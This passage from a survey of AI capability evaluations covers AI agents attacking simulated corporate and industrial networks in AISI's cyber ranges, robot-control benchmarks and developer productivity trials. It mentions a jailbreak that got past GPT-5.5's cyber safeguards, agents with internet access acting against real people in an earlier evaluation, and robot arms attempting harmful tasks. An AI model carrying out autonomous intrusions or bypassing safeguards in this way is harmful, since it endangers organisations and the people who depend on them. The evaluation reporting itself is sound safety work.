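|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | about 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
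| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | – | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Ten runs are too few to detect small differences between models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the first Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is not evidence that either is better. A later AISI post gives GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. Even the rise from three successes to six could be luck, although the newer Mythos version also finished a second range that no model had completed before.

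If all 32 steps were equally hard and the agent had one try at each, it would need about a 96% chance of success per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60% of the time. In practice, some models stall at particular points. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then got stuck. AISI cannot tell from this whether a model lacks the skill for the next step or is failing to sustain a long plan.

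A 30% success rate is still useful to an attacker, because five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. A failed attempt costs only money on an undefended network, but where there are defenders, one noisy failure can alert them and spoil later attempts.

The second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that this attack, too, begins after the agent has gained access to the network. The first Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both got stuck on the ordinary IT systems that come before the industrial part, so their failures are not evidence that AI is bad at attacking control systems. The newer Mythos version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

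Those successes show that a model can get from ordinary computers to a control system and complete an attack there, at least in a small simulated network without defenders. They do not show that it could do the same at a working plant, where operators may notice that something is wrong and separate safety equipment may shut down the machinery. They also give no direct evidence of how much physical damage a real attack would cause.

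*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, used ranges with some defences on individual computers. It found that the models of mid-2026 could sometimes get past these defences and advance through networks resembling those of companies. But the agents overlooked less obvious ways in, performed very differently from one run to the next and struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in. They also left warning signs when they met defences. A good security team could have used those signs, but a range without defenders does not measure this.

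### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The work took five months, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two such models had succeeded.

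The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* lists its protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic defences on individual machines. The agents had a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research section, and it had not planted a route to that goal.

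GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut the model's twelfth run short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

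Twelve successes out of twelve are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The Astra models formed hypotheses about unfamiliar systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways, and some of them matter more than others.

The most important limitation is probably the absence of human defenders. The range had automatic defences, but no person or AI responded to the intrusion. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team plenty of time to notice. However, many organisations have no such team, or none that works at night.

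The agents also started with more access than AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore evidence of what a model can do once it is inside a network, but not much evidence of whether it could get in. The comparison with The Last Ones is still fair in this respect, since agents start inside that network too. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

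AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections, including a feature that guards stored login details, because they did not work well on the range's simulated machines. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Either could have made the task easier, but measuring by how much would require new runs with the protections on and the updates installed.

The network's small size and simplicity could make it either easier or harder to attack than a real one. It had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so the result may not carry over to them. But it had no real users to make mistakes and no forgotten old systems, which often give attackers an opening. The NCSC's Peter Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive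 Capabilities*.

AISI turned off the models' safeguards, the measures that make them refuse or block harmful requests. Safeguards make a model's hacking skill harder for criminals to use, but they don't remove the skill, and they can sometimes be bypassed. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its researchers took six hours to develop a way past the safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated its defences.

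GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are the best evidence that these concessions did not make the range easy. It was a leading model a few months earlier, yet it never succeeded on the same test. The Astra results may understate what those models can do, because AISI did not try larger budgets, better harnesses or a human guide.

Haigh's reading seems about right. He said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off as a precaution. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an earlier cyber evaluation in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations.

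### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and the rating determines which safeguards a model needs. GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models had reached at most "High" for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it confirmed the "Critical" rating, its first at that level.

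OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's evidence came mostly from exploit writing. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model might have seen solutions to these in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra achieved much higher success rates than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two unreported flaws. In assessments led by human experts, it found unknown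 flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

These results are impressive, but the published case for the first condition is incomplete, because a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems and the model failed Irregular's Elite challenges. Zero Energy is more relevant to the second condition, because AISI gave the models only a goal and the network had no planned route. AISI thinks the behaviour it saw supports the Critical rating for both Astra models, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. This support is more valuable than another of OpenAI's own tests because it comes from outside the company. However, the models had extra starting access, so the test did not show an attack from start to finish.

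The rating describes what a model can do with the right tools and access, not what an ordinary customer can get it to do. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, the model itself refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards also include layers of monitoring beyond the model's own refusals.

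### How far behind open-weight models are

Such safeguards work only while the developer controls access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

AISI estimated in mid-2026 how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matched. On isolated challenges, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the range The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. The range result is less certain because AISI had so few ranges.

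In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, about three months after Mythos Preview first did. Its average is a better guide to how far it lags behind the best US models. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was five months older, while the best US models averaged 28.5 by then.

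The gap was wider in exploit writing. Kimi K3 gained full control in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. AISI had already warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

If a lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. Haigh uses a slightly shorter lag of four to six months and expects comparable open models sometime in 2027. Such models may also be cheap to run. A full 100-million-token run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model.

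## Laboratory and simulator tests of robot control

Tests of robot control require speed and physical precision as well as reasoning, and results differ greatly between general language models and policies trained specifically to control robots. Researchers test language models such as Claude and GPT to learn what they can do when connected to a robot. The main uncertainty about robot policies is whether their training carries over to unfamiliar rooms and objects.

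### Language models as planners

In early experiments, language models did not directly control robots' movements. In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to break an instruction into steps, such as fetching a rag before cleaning up a spill, while other software controlled the movements, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

*Butter-Bench* (2025), a test from the company Andon Labs, showed that AI models' trouble with robots came from poor planning as well as a lack of dexterity. Andon Labs used a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner because it is easy to drive. The model chose from simple commands such as "go forward" and "rotate" to complete parts of a request to pass the butter, including working out which of several parcels probably contained butter (one had a snowflake symbol). The best models scored 40%, while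 people who steered the same robot from a computer averaged 95%. The models often turned too far and lost track of where the robot was.

### Four ways to control a robot

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader comparison for Anthropic, *Claude plays robotics*. They tested twelve models from several companies, mostly in simulation, on a fixed robot arm, a four-legged robot (the Unitree Go2) and a humanoid with 29 joints (the Unitree G1). They also varied how much of the work they left to the model.

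Under direct control, the model chooses every movement. For the legged robots, this means setting forces at the joints, and a robot needs about 83 new commands a second to stay upright. Models that answer without reasoning first manage 0.2 to 0.4 a second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow, so a real robot controlled by today's models would fall. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while each model worked out its next command, which is a reasonable way to estimate what an equally able but much faster model could do. With the simulator paused, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced from an upright start but could not make it stand up.

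A fixed arm can wait between movements, so the researchers didn't pause the simulation while the model chose the next one. They used 40 tasks from LIBERO, a common set of simulated tests that includes kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, but no coordinates. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest rate, with 11 successes in 200 attempts. Newer models generally got further into a task than older ones before failing.

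Much of the difficulty was in judging where objects were. The researchers gave the models a cursor, a small red cross on the image from the gripper's camera. A model could move the cross to learn which object was under it and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%.

A model can get round the speed problem by writing a Python program in advance that reads the sensors and sends the commands at full speed. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to show stable balance. Few models managed this robustly on their first attempt. When the robot's starting positions included lying on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet.

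A model can also train its own policy. It writes a reward function, a formula that scores each attempt at the task, and designs a small neural network. Training then runs in the simulator, for up to four hours in this study, and adjusts the network towards movements that earn more reward. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies for the legged robots. On simpler problems such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did worse by training a policy than by writing a program, since training requires many design choices that depend on one another. No model got the humanoid up from the floor in any attempt, and there were usually 35 attempts per model and method.

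The models did best when they supervised a pretrained policy. For the four-legged robot, a walking policy moved the legs and the model only set speed and direction. Mythos Preview had the highest average score across eleven navigation tasks, 54 out of 100. The models could complete simple tasks but failed when they had to remember a layout or plan a long route. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever finished one long course that they had to plan from a map, even after 20 practice runs. A compass reading improved the results in every configuration the researchers tried.

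The researchers also tested the models on a real Go2, but ran too few trials to calculate success rates. Every model failed to guide it around a loop of office corridors. Grok 4.1 Fast drove it towards the reflection of a table in a glass door, and the researchers had to stop the robot.

For the arm, the ready-made policy was MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Success rates were far higher than under direct control, but every language model did worse than MolmoAct did alone, which was an 86% success rate, according to Understanding Robots. Mythos Preview in particular overruled MolmoAct too often. On three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, supervision helped, and Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts. The size of this benefit is uncertain because there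 were only 36 attempts per model. The results suggest that supervision by a language model lowers success on tasks the policy can already do but helps on tasks it can't.

The same model can therefore look almost helpless or fairly competent depending on what its developers connect it to. Anthropic gives a similar caution about Project Fetch, its experiments with a robot dog, because none of the tasks involved low-level control.

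### Building blocks and exact coordinates

The help can also come as ready-made commands. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes CaP-X, a study by researchers at Nvidia and three US universities. They asked twelve models to write control programs for seven tasks, from lifting a cube to coordinating two arms. When the models had commands such as "grasp object X and lift it", they only needed to put them in the right order. Success rates fell sharply when the researchers replaced these commands with the separate steps they combine, such as picking out the object in the image, planning a grip and calculating the joint angles. No model matched the reliability of human-written programs in a single attempt.

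A better harness recovered much of the loss. It generated nine candidate programs at a time, described in words what had changed after each step, and saved useful pieces of code from successful runs. Using only the low-level steps, this system matched or beat human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. The models evidently had more of the necessary knowledge than their first attempts suggested. However, the method relies partly on repeated trials, which are easy to run in a simulator but can break real dishes.

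Simulators can give a model information that a real robot would have to obtain itself. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write programs for 120 LIBERO tasks. The model received the exact position of every object and could rerun a task until it succeeded or gave up. It succeeded on 84.9% of the tasks, or 70.6% when limited to ten tries per task. In Anthropic's tests on 40 LIBERO tasks, where models controlled the robot directly, none exceeded 5.5%. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much each kind of help contributed, but a LIBERO score is hard to interpret without knowing what help the model had. On another simulated benchmark, the same system had exact positions but failed every time at fitting a peg into a hole, which requires sub-centimetre accuracy.

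A more recent system, HomeBody, applies the ready-made approach to a real humanoid. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that researchers from Stanford and Caltech let GPT-6 Astra direct a Unitree G1 through five prepared skills, including grasping and opening drawers. Astra chose what to do and where, and a laptop calculated the arm movements. The robot threw away spoiled milk and found a person's tablets in a drawer, in a kitchen it had no training data from. It stood still while Astra worked out each step, and part of the drawer video runs at 14 times normal speed. The team has shown two tasks in one laboratory kitchen, so the tests show that the approach can work but not how often it would.

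### Real arms under direct control

Anthropic's results were soon out of date. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, two months after *Claude plays robotics*, could steer real robot arms by specifying where the gripper should go. Robocurve, an independent evaluator, tested several models on placing a block in a bowl. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%, according to Understanding Robots. Berliner Zeitung reports that Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 in 8 of 20. On a harder task, Astra succeeded in only 2 of 20 attempts.

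Robocurve also compared the two language models with MolmoAct2, the successor to MolmoAct. A robot ought to refuse all five tasks in the test, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, but the completion rates still measure skill. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Astra completed 60 of the 97 trials it attempted, Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2 completed 6 of 71. Fable refused one task every time, so the models did not attempt the same mix of tasks. An arm overheated in 25 of the 300 trials, a failure that most simulators leave out. Removing those trials raises each model's completion rate by less than three percentage points.

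In another Robocurve test, MolmoAct2 completed none of 100 trials with stationery, whereas its predecessor scored 86% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The models and tasks differ, so the two results don't cleanly compare simulation with reality. Still, a high score on a familiar simulated benchmark was evidently a poor predictor of how this family of policies would perform with new objects on real arms.

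Speed was still a serious weakness of the language models. Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes to put a block into a bowl covered with paper, while a specialised model took seven seconds. The delay is harmless when the block lies still and the arm is bolted to a table, but it would matter a great deal if the object were rolling or a person reached into the robot's path.

Better software can remove some of the waiting. Robocurve added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, gives the results for standing three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average cost of $164. With the new tools, it succeeded in all 10, with a median time of 4 minutes and a cost of about $13 per attempt. Ten attempts are too few to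 measure either success rate precisely. Astra became about four times as fast without any change to the model, though four minutes is still very slow for this task.

### AA-Robotics-Sim

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, began its robot tests in October 2026 with AA-Robotics v0.1, in which language models controlled physical arms in its laboratory. On 25 November it added AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, which uses a simulated Unitree G1. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes the design, in which nine models each attempted ten household and industrial tasks by writing and running code while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The test therefore measures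 how well models apply what they learned in practice to new scenes, but only within the same simulator.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, but it fully succeeded in only 61 of its 100 scored episodes. A full success earns 100 points and failures can earn partial credit, so Astra's 39 failures must have averaged about 26 points each. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 full successes. The number of full successes is the better measure for anyone who wants the work finished, because someone still has to complete a partly done task, such as moving a plate left halfway to the dishwasher.

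Success also varied sharply between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Every model walked the robot to its goal without moving a package in every navigation episode. Astra also succeeded in every episode of three other tasks: playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. These three tasks and navigation account for 40 of its 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes of the other six tasks.

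In the dishwasher task, the robot had to move a single dish from a table to the rack. The nine models together succeeded in 5 of 90 episodes. None of them got any laundry into the washing machine. Grasping was a persistent problem. According to Laurente-Ticong, in every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. This method is much less suitable for a plate or a sock. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although Artificial Analysis had told them it was fragile.

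The scores have nevertheless risen quickly from one version of a model to the next:

| Model family | Earlier version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 46.1 (GPT-6) | 71.0 (GPT-6.2) |
| OpenAI Sol | 33.1 (GPT-6.1) | 53.7 (GPT-6.2) |
| Claude Fable | 29.1 (5.1) | 57.5 (5.2) |

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than three months before the test. The scores include partial credit, so these gains don't translate directly into finished tasks. The laundry results show that some abilities were still missing altogether.

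Longer jobs are harder still. Robots' Last Exam, which published its first results three days later, tests nine models on 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that no model finished any of them with a simulated two-armed robot. When the models instead controlled free-floating grippers and a free-floating camera, Fable 5.2 finished five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When the developers split the work into 80 separate tasks and prepared the starting position for each, Fable 5.2 completed 46.

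The results with free-floating grippers suggest that the limits of a robot's arms and joints cause part of the difficulty, but even without a body the models failed to finish most of the workflows. Fable 5.2 did better than Astra on these workflows and worse on AA-Robotics-Sim. With only 16 workflows, the difference between five successes and one could be chance, so it is too early to say which model controls robots better.

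### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model returns its movements as lists of numbers. Many such models use readings from the robot's joints as well as the camera images and the instruction. In symbols:

(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ) = π(images, joint readings, instruction)

Here π is the trained policy and each a is one command. For an arm with a gripper, a command usually has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. After each set of commands, the policy receives new images and produces the next set. Developers train the policy on demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers the robot. At each moment in a recording, they compare the policy's output with what the person did and adjust the policy's parameters to reduce the difference.

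Google's RT-2, from 2023, was the first model of this kind. Understanding Robots explains that Google's researchers trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could return only one to three commands a second. Later models are smaller and plan further ahead. Physical Intelligence's π0 has 3.3 billion parameters and takes 73 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, so the robot can move smoothly while the model prepares the next second. But a robot that carries out the whole second before looking again will react late if something slips.

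Some developers split the work between a slow network and a fast one. *Helix*, from the California robot company Figure, describes a system in which the slower network interprets the scene and the instruction, and the faster one turns the result into movements 200 times a second. The successor system, Helix 02, adds a third network, with only 10 million parameters, that corrects balance 1,000 times a second.

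The small size that makes these policies fast also limits their general knowledge. This shows up on RoboDojo, the simulated benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built systems. GPT-6 Astra had earlier held first place briefly. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that, across the 42 tasks, Astra did very well on those that required some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise handling, such as inserting tubes into a rack. The best specialised policies showed the opposite pattern. Astra came first because RoboDojo contains enough knowledge tasks, and a couple more precision tasks might have put another model on top. RoboDojo's organisers have since separated general models from specialised policies on the leaderboard.

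### RLBench and BEHAVIOR-1K

Two scores from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) are often used to show how unreliable robots are. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka* reports that the best systems succeed almost 90% of the time on RLBench, but that the best result on BEHAVIOR-1K, a collection of 1,000 household tasks, is 12.4%. Both benchmarks run in simulation, but their tasks differ. RLBench mostly has an arm perform short tabletop tasks such as opening a drawer, whereas BEHAVIOR-1K requires a robot to move around a home and complete long chores with many steps. The gap therefore reflects the difference in tasks, not a difference between controlled laboratory conditions and the real world, as Bug presents it.

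The comparison therefore shows how much harder long chores are than short ones, but it does not measure how much less often a policy succeeds outside the simulator. The figures were public by April 2026, so they describe the best systems of early 2026 and predate GPT-6 Astra and Figure's latest policy.

Simulator tests can overstate a policy's ability, even when the tasks are difficult. NVIDIA, which has developed its own robot benchmark, warns that training and test scenes nearly always come from the same visual source. A policy can then do well partly because the test looks like its training data. Tsui and colleagues cite research in which the success rates of vision-language-action models fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the scene. Friction, weight and contact are also hard to simulate accurately, and they matter most when a robot handles objects.

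### Helix 2.5 in 30 homes

In September 2026, Figure reported that it had tested Helix 2.5 on humanoid robots in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes from which it had no training data. The robots tried to tidy toys in a living room, fold towels and make a bed, chores they had learned elsewhere with other toys, towels and bedding. They succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56% (爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026)).

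Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure set the criteria for its household robot tests in advance, gave no partial credit and counted any human intervention for safety as a failure. A robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute per toy. It had to fold a towel in no more than three minutes, with the four corners within about an inch of one another. For each chore, Figure used the same fixed version of the policy in all the homes, and the graders worked blind.

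Figure attributes the result to Index, a large collection of videos in which people go about everyday activities. The participants record them with a phone app or wearable cameras, and had uploaded more than 16 million by the time of Figure's *Introducing Index*. To measure the effect, Figure trained two policies with the same design and the same task data. One started from random parameters and succeeded 9% of the time. Helix 2.5, which had first trained on Index, reached 56%. (Леви, in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, puts the lower figure at 8.3%.)

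Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that the human videos caused the improvement. It doesn't show that they work better than the usual starting point, a language model that handles images, which Figure had used for Helix 02. The only evidence on that is a looser comparison, in which Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, did about as well in 30 unfamiliar homes as Helix 02 had done in a single place where Figure had collected data beforehand. In its survey of what robots can do, Epoch AI advises against assuming transfer unless a test explicitly shows it, which Figure's test does for these three chores.

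A robot that completes only 56% of whole chores may still handle each object quite reliably. If it has to pick up 14 toys and has a 96% chance of success with each, it will clear the room about 56% of the time. PYMNTS gives the same 96% success rate for Google DeepMind's robots on the Mercedes-Benz sorting line. Figure's and Google DeepMind's systems may therefore be closer in skill than their rates of 56% and 96% suggest, although Figure's rate is an average over three chores and the factory rate may not be per part. To clear the room 99% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.93% of the toys.

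The choice of chores favoured the robot because toys, towels and bedding rarely break when dropped, and mistakes are easy to undo. None of the chores involved wet dishes, glass or a hot pan. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure itself says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

Figure also chose the homes and ran the trials. Its published rules make the result more credible than a video, such as the one it released in January 2026 of Helix 02 unloading and reloading a dishwasher, with 61 actions in four minutes and no human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rate and did not say how many attempts the film took. The dishes were plastic. Helix 02 also relied on data from the places where it would work, so the film is weak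 evidence of how it would perform in other kitchens.

This is a general problem with the leading American robot-control policies. Understanding Robots finds almost no independent tests of them, because companies such as Figure, Generalist and Skild publish videos and blog posts but don't release their models. By contrast, anyone can pay to connect a language model to a robot and record its failures. Purpose-trained policies may therefore look better than they are in the companies' videos, or worse if judged by the open models that outsiders can test.

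## Controlled trials of people working with and without AI

Testing a model on its own shows what it can do, which may be very different from how much it changes what people can do (its "uplift"). Someone who asks the wrong questions or believes a wrong answer will get less from a model than its test scores suggest, but people can also supply what a model lacks, such as hands. Controlled trials measure uplift by randomly choosing who works with AI or which tasks they may use it for.

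Suppose that 20 out of 100 people finish a task without AI, and 30 out of another 100 finish it with AI. The uplift is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which divides one success rate by the other, is 30/20, or 1.5. The odds ratio compares successes per failure, so it is 30/70 divided by 20/80, or about 1.7. An odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same results, so it makes the effect look larger. When nearly everyone finishes, researchers compare times instead. A fall from 60 minutes to 45 is a 25% reduction in time, or a 1.33-times speed-up.

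The model's score when working alone does not determine any of these numbers. A model that could do the task 80% of the time by itself might still add only ten successes if most people ignored its advice.

### Experienced developers in early 2025

In the best-known trial in software, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers worked on large open-source projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude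 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The coin toss decided task by task whether developers could use AI, so each developer worked both with and without it, and differences in skill between developers could not easily distort the comparison. The developers also defined each task before the toss, so the result could not improve just because developers using AI split one job into several smaller ones.

METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so its size is quite uncertain. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

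In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the output, which may partly explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they reported that the AI did not use their unwritten knowledge of their projects.

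A trial of sixteen developers in one unusual setting cannot show how AI affects programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the trial, assuming that the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase in the time taken, and the chance of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%.

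Trials in other settings had found gains. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a programming task 55.8% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task, a very basic web server, probably resembled a lot of the model's training data. In three larger trials, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, those with an assistant that suggested code completions finished 26% more tasks, according to Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026). Less experienced developers gained more. That agrees with METR's result, since METR had chosen developers who already knew their code unusually well.

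### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

Becker, Rush and colleagues warn in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that these figures are unreliable. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

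For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five and make no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI would speed up, the saving on the remaining seven is 14%.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. Timing tasks had also become harder, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran.

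The 19% slowdown is therefore best read as a result about experts using early-2025 tools on their own code. It is poor evidence about agents in late 2026, which can complete far longer tasks. How much AI helps today remains uncertain, partly because the people who benefit most are the least willing to join a trial that might require them to work without it.

Asking people directly avoids that problem, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. The developers in the 2025 trial were wrong even about whether it had made them faster. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR sees reasons to doubt the size. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined seven METR employees' sessions with a coding agent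 and estimated that they finished the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster. The author believes the true gain in productivity was much smaller.

AI changes which tasks people choose, so time savings can overstate the real gain. If a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten, the saving appears to be nine hours. But if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, the real gain is the dashboard's value minus the hour spent on it. Faster coding can also create work for other people. Chen and Stratton's observational study of 718 firms, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), found that agents made coding more productive but lengthened code reviews, so firms' output rose by less than coding productivity did.

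### Fixed tasks and understanding

METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the selection of tasks by giving everyone the same one, making a model-training script run faster. It also gave everyone AI, so nobody had to work without it, but this means METR cannot use the pilot to calculate uplift over working without AI.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people understand the code they end up with, which finishing times don't show. The researchers asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. The trial compared an agent that edited the code directly with a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so that students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both used GPT-4.1, an old model by the time of publication.

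Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. In a second task, all the students had to extend their games without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, but only because they started with more complete games. Once the researchers adjusted for that, those who had used the agent did worse.

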